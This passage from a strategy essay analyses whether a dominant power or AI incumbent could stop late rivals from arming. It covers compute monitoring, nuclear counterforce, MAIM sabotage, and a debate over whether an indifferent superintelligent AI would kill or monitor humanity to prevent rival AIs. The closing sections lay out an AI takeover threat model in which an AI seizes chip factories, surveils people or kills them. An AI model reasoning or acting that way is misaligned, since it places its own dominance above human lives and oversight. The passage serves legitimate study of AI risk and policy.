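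Such a threat protects only the people an armed party chooses to protect. North Korea's weapons help keep its government in power, but that doesn't necessarily protect its people. The threat also fails if the more ruthless side has spread out, made backups and no longer values anything the weaker side can reach.

The usual reply is that deterrence fails as the number of armed actors grows. Someone may be irrational, want to die for a cause, or lose control of an AI. Suppose each armed party has an independent 0.1 percent chance per year of using its weapon despite the threat of retaliation. Over 50 years, the chance at least one does so is about 10 percent with two armed parties, 36 percent with nine (today's number of nuclear-armed states), and 99 percent with a hundred. Retaliation is also a poor deterrent if nobody can tell who attacked.

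Under the same assumption, an incumbent facing one armed rival has about a 5 percent chance of suffering such an attack over 50 years. It might accept that risk rather than start a war. But if more rivals are likely to appear, or if sparing the first encourages others to arm, the incumbent has much more to gain from stopping any of them from getting such weapons.

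## Whether the incumbent could stop a late rival before it is armed

To deter the incumbent, a rival must first come into existence, gather resources, develop a weapon, put it within reach of a target, and keep it through any attack the incumbent makes. If the incumbent could reliably block one of these steps, it would never have to decide how much damage it would accept from the rival.

The incumbent gets five chances to stop each rival, but it may have to keep succeeding for centuries. If a rival had a 60 percent chance of completing each step, and the steps were independent, about 8 percent of rivals would complete all five. Over 30 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 91 percent.

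### Watching the computers

The incumbent could start by monitoring the computers a rival AI would need. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, explains how in Perry World House's essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). A few companies make most advanced chips, large training centers need a lot of construction and electricity, and a chip can do only so many calculations per second. Inspectors who know where the chips are can work out the most computation those chips could have done, then subtract what their owners can account for. The remainder is "dark compute", or unaccounted-for computing power, and the aim is to reduce it to an acceptable level.

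This accounting has gaps. A country can operate a data center in another country, and outside signs alone probably won't show whether a data center is doing civilian or military work. Better training methods let the same chips achieve more. Brundage thinks inspectors could check the most advanced systems but not the many smaller ones, which is a problem if a late rival can be small.

An incumbent that already dominated the world could take over the chip factories, or build chips that it could switch off remotely. It would still have to watch its own machines, since a rival might begin as a stolen or altered copy of the incumbent.

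### How long a head start lasts

The amount of dark compute that is safe to ignore keeps shrinking, because training gets cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of a program that sorts images with 93 percent accuracy. Training it cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They write an AI's performance, p, as

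p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money spent on training, f_h gives the amount of computation that money buys, and f_a gives the performance that computation produces. Both functions improve over time, with two effects. Under the access effect, any given level of performance gets cheaper, so more actors can reach it. Under the performance effect, any given budget buys better performance, so the biggest spenders move on to new capabilities. If everyone shares equally in the improvements, dangerous capabilities appear first in the leaders' systems and reach weaker actors later.

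The incumbent can use that delay to prepare. Pilz and colleagues cite figures showing that hardware's computation per dollar doubled about every two years, while the computation needed for the image task halved every nine months. Together, these trends halve the cost of training for that task about every 6.5 months. A rival with a thousandth of the incumbent's budget would need ten halvings, or about 5.4 years, to train what the incumbent can train today. A rival with a millionth of the budget would need about 11 years. So increasing the incumbent's budget advantage from a thousandfold to a millionfold only doubles its time to prepare, as with self-replicating machines.

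These rates come from older hardware and image recognition, so they are only a rough guide. If AI sped up this progress tenfold, the 5.4 years would shrink to about six and a half months. The incumbent could repair a lot of software in that time but might not be able to build many filters or shelters.

Pilz and colleagues suggest using the delay to find software flaws with the better model before weaker models can exploit them. Leaders can lengthen the delay by spending more and keeping their discoveries secret. Theft or public release of a trained model can end the delay at once.

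A performance ceiling also weakens the leader's advantage. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so leaders have had little room to improve and others have caught up. Weapons may have similar ceilings. Once a rival can design a pathogen that would cause a catastrophe, being able to design a worse one doesn't make the incumbent safer.

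The incumbent might still use its better AI to build a defense, unless the technology strongly favors attack. Pilz and colleagues think biotechnology may be such a technology, and that even better models can't provide adequate protection against it. The incumbent's head start would then be useful mainly for keeping the technology from spreading.

### Building the weapon and putting it in place

James Fearon, in the Perry World House collection, points out that even a brilliant plan for drone swarms needs factories, production processes and thousands of small decisions before an army can use it. An incumbent could watch for a rival's factories.

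Some weapons would be much harder to spot while they are being built. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy says rivals might never notice AI that improves the analysis of existing intelligence, but they could see ocean sensors and missile defenses being deployed. By the same logic, a late rival could finish a cyberweapon before the incumbent noticed, but probably not a missile force. A pathogen falls in between. According to Fearon, the need to produce biological or chemical agents on an industrial scale may have held back terrorists, and production on that scale is easier to detect. An agent that spreads by itself wouldn't have to be produced in such large quantities.

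The incumbent could also try to stop the weapon on its way to the target. Fearon doubts this would work reliably, because smugglers get huge volumes of drugs into countries that try hard to keep them out, and could bring in small nuclear devices the same way. Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia before using them against airfields in 2025.

### Could a large AI lead expose a nuclear arsenal?

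If the rival deploys a weapon, the incumbent can still try to destroy it before the rival can use it. The closest evidence comes from the debate about whether AI could help one nuclear state destroy another's arsenal before the other state can retaliate.

Several authors think the incumbent might be able to stop a late rival before it is armed. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that AI could make it much easier to locate warheads, missiles and submarines. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn of a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide. AI might find submarines by combining sonar with magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls and satellite radar that picks up faint wakes. It could also search satellite images for the trucks that carry mobile missiles, greatly reducing the area an attacker would have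 to bomb. The US Navy set a partial precedent at times between the 1960s and the 1980s, when it was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow gaps to reach the open ocean.

The blogger pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, makes a detailed case for a surprise attack in peacetime. Russia and China then keep their mobile launchers at base, and most submarines are in port, so the attacker has to find only the few submarines at sea. Missiles fired from near the coast or from orbit could arrive in under 10 minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a response. Interceptors, including about 100,000 in orbit, would deal with whatever survived. (At 1,600 for each fast-burning missile, the American Physical Society's minimum, that is enough for about 60 missiles launched together from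 one area.)

The essay estimates that a country could reach this position two to five years after gaining a large enough lead in AI. The estimate covers technical feasibility, not whether a government would take the risk, and it depends on AI cutting the cost of large space systems by orders of magnitude.

Winter-Levy and his coauthor Nikita Lalwani are more skeptical. The search area at sea covers tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Even without advanced AI, the defender can make the search harder by playing recordings of submarines underwater, hanging netting over roads, building decoy trucks and driving its launchers faster. Fearon adds that a general can choose between plans by flipping a coin in private, which even a superintelligence couldn't predict. He also passes on a suggestion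 to hide missile submarines in large lakes, such as Superior or Baikal, where hostile navies can't follow.

Destroying the command system might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a letter in which the prime minister may have ordered a launch if the country is destroyed.

The attacker can't rehearse the whole operation, and it has to destroy almost everything at once. If an arsenal consists of 110 separate targets and the attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one, it has only a 33 percent chance of destroying them all.

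The skeptics seem to have the better case as long as defenders have time to respond, but defenders may not have that time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that America began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and should finish it in 2031. Lalwani and Winter-Levy accept that AI could open dangerous "windows of vulnerability" if it advances faster than states adapt. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that even a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis.

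### A rival with no arsenal yet

Today's nuclear states built their arsenals before anyone had a large lead in AI, and some have spent decades learning to hide them. A late rival would have to build its first weapon while a much more capable incumbent was already looking for it. If it had three weapons instead of 110, and the same 99 percent chance of losing each, it would have a 97 percent chance of losing all three. It could use decoys too, but it would have to build those without the incumbent noticing.

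The incumbent also risks much less by attacking early. In the model of a nuclear standoff in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

V* = [I + (1 − π)D] / π

where I is the cost of acting, π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, and D is the damage if it doesn't. With invented values of I = 1, D = 100 and π = 0.9, the prize has to be worth at least 12.2. If the rival has no weapon yet, D is zero and the threshold falls to 1.1. Even with only a 50 percent chance of success, it would be just 2, and the incumbent could try again after a failure.

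Uncertainty gives the rival some protection. If the incumbent thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an apparently unarmed rival has a hidden weapon, the expected value of D is 10 and the threshold doubles to 2.2. That is still far below 12.2, so a bluff protects the rival much less than a known arsenal would.

An incumbent doesn't always use such an opportunity. The United States had nuclear weapons for several years before the Soviet Union did but didn't attack it. Winter-Levy argues that American leaders held back because they thought the public wouldn't tolerate an unprovoked nuclear strike, and because they didn't want another war or to look like the aggressor. An incumbent AI might have no public to answer to. Karl Mueller, also writing in the Perry World House collection, thinks a preventive attack could appeal to a state that already had advanced AI and wanted to keep its advantage.

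### Sabotage before anyone dominates

Weaker states could also use prevention to stop a dominant power from emerging. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one state seems close to building an AI that would let it dominate the others, the others would sabotage its project, starting with cyberattacks and moving on to physical attacks if necessary. The threat of sabotage should deter states from trying to race ahead. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that MAIM relies on preemption rather than retaliation.

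Their main red line is "intelligence recursion", in which AIs develop their successors without human help. They cite projections that producing superintelligence this way would take months or years, which would give rivals time to act. They also think the data centers involved would be too large and hot to hide easily underground.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the threat is credible. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Neither side would have an obvious moment to attack, so each would watch the other with near paranoia and might start a war by mistake. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, and would prefer promises not to attack, better intelligence, continued investment in AI, and defenses that let each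 country withstand an attack.

Another objection, from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, is that a state loses its AI program whether it gives in or suffers the attack, so it may as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting the program against sabotage would use up resources and slow the program down. They also deny that red lines have to be precise. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and nobody seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be.

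Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the argument for MAIM into three claims. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months. If it did so, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25 percent, so by his estimate MAIM probably won't prevent an incumbent from emerging.

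An established incumbent could use the same methods against a late rival at less risk, because an unarmed rival can't threaten a world war in response. The incumbent would still face Mazarr's problem of deciding when a project has become dangerous. But false alarms would do it little harm, so it might attack on weak evidence, or try to remove anyone who could start such a project.

### Would an incumbent kill everyone to prevent a rival?

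Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes an extreme version of this last possibility in *But why would the AI kill us?*. He argues that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, and that the second might be a real threat to the first even if people alone weren't. He concludes that an AI that didn't care about people at all would find it easier to kill them than to protect everything it built from whatever they built next. He also quotes an older argument by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that an indifferent AI could use our atoms for something else. That argument would apply even if people could never build a rival.

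In a footnote, Soares rejects monitoring people as much harder than killing them, because clever people would keep trying to get around it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in the comments. He thought that even a moderately advanced civilization could keep the chance of serious trouble from humanity much lower than one in a billion, using far less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter suggested assigning several superintelligent AI guards to each person.

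The share of an incumbent's power that such guards would use depends on how far the incumbent has expanded. If each of 8.2 billion people had ten guards, and each guard used 100 watts, about as much as a human body, the guards would use 8.2 terawatts, roughly 40 percent of the power humanity uses today. That would be a noticeable share for an incumbent confined to Earth, but only about one part in 50 trillion for one that had captured the Sun's output.

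Christiano also thought killing people might be the easiest way for an AI to win if it is weak or is fighting another AI of similar strength. But a weak incumbent may still depend on people. An incumbent's motive to kill people to prevent a rival is therefore strongest after it stops needing them but before it can easily guard them.

During that period, the incumbent could control computing hardware instead. Seizing the few factories that make advanced chips would be a much smaller job than killing everyone. It would also have to collect existing chips, because better training methods would keep making them more useful. If the computation needed for a dangerous AI halved every nine months, a task that takes a million chips today would take one chip after 15 years. Progress would probably be slower without large computers for experiments, so the incumbent might have decades to set up better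 monitoring.

Killing people is also risky, because if an attempt failed, the survivors would have every reason to build a rival, and anyone with a hidden weapon would have little reason not to use it. Christiano also argued that when keeping people alive takes so few resources, even a very slight preference for keeping them alive, or for killing them, would matter more than the resources at stake. Soares replied that his essay was only about an AI with no such preference. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something similar to humans, but expected such an AI to replace people with a version it liked better.

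The incumbent could also offer to let people live and leave them some resources if they promise not to build another superintelligence. Billions of people can't all be trusted to keep that promise, so the incumbent would still need to monitor them, though their cooperation could make this easier.

People would find it even harder to hold the incumbent to its side of a bargain. Delaney sees the same problem between states, because a country that becomes dominant no longer faces the pressures that normally make it keep its promises. He suggests the United States could train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a new AI without that safeguard. A similar safeguard for humanity would have to be working before the incumbent took over.
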